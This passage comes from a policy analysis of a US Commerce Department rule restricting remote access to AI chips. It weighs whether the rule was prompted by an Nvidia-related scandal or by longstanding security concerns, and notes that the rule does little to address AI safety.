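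The reasons were still economic, and the assurance about security is hard to assess because neither the government nor Nvidia has said what it was based on. Nvidia's own inquiry was continuing, the Securities and Exchange Commission was reportedly examining whether the company had misled investors, and House investigators had not yet questioned Huang. According to the committee's summary, he later testified that Alice Huang had at least once had unmonitored access to his phone and computer in China. Nvidia's board created a committee of independent directors to oversee export controls and began looking for a chief compliance officer.

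### Security, scandal or both

Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to the Huang scandal. The rule did follow the scandal, but officials could not have written 132 pages amending ten parts of the export regulations in the few days after Huang resigned. The Bureau of Industry and Security had asked the public in 2023 how it should deal with remote access, and in January 2026 it required buyers of H200s to guard against unauthorised remote use. The House had also passed Representative Michael Lawler's bill on remote access. The rule also covers chip factories and Brazil, which a hurried response to Megaspeed would not have needed to address.

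Johnson noted that BIS had issued the rule without first taking public comments, a procedure often reserved for emergencies. BIS had issued its 2022 and 2023 chip limits the same way, so this is weak evidence of panic.

Security concerns shaped the rule's contents during its long preparation, but the scandal probably determined why it appeared in November. Officials had known about the gap for three years, and the administration had left it open while approving large chip sales. By November, Bessent was criticising Commerce in public, and Morrison Foerster noted predictions of intense scrutiny from Congress. The scandal most likely made further delay too damaging and strengthened the officials who already wanted the rule. If drafts from before October turn out to contain the five-country list and a planned November release, the scandal mattered less than this account suggests.

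Despite the pushback, BIS kept its policy of considering H200 sales to China. A later Commerce Secretary could also undo the limit on rentals as easily as BIS had imposed it. Lawler's bill would be harder to reverse, since Congress would have to change the law again.

AI safety hardly figures in the rule. BIS explains in a footnote that the rule uses the term "Super Intelligence" because an executive order had substituted it for "artificial intelligence", so the wording doesn't indicate a concern about AI escaping human control. The dangers the rule describes are more effective weapons, cyber attacks, theft of algorithms and disinformation, all as threats to American security or foreign policy. Some of these, such as weapons of mass destruction, are also safety concerns. But the new duties depend on where a customer has its headquarters, not on what its model can do or whether anyone has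 tested it. An American company could train the same model in the same Malaysian data centre and would only have to send BIS a report on the chips. The rule also repealed the earlier controls on model weights.
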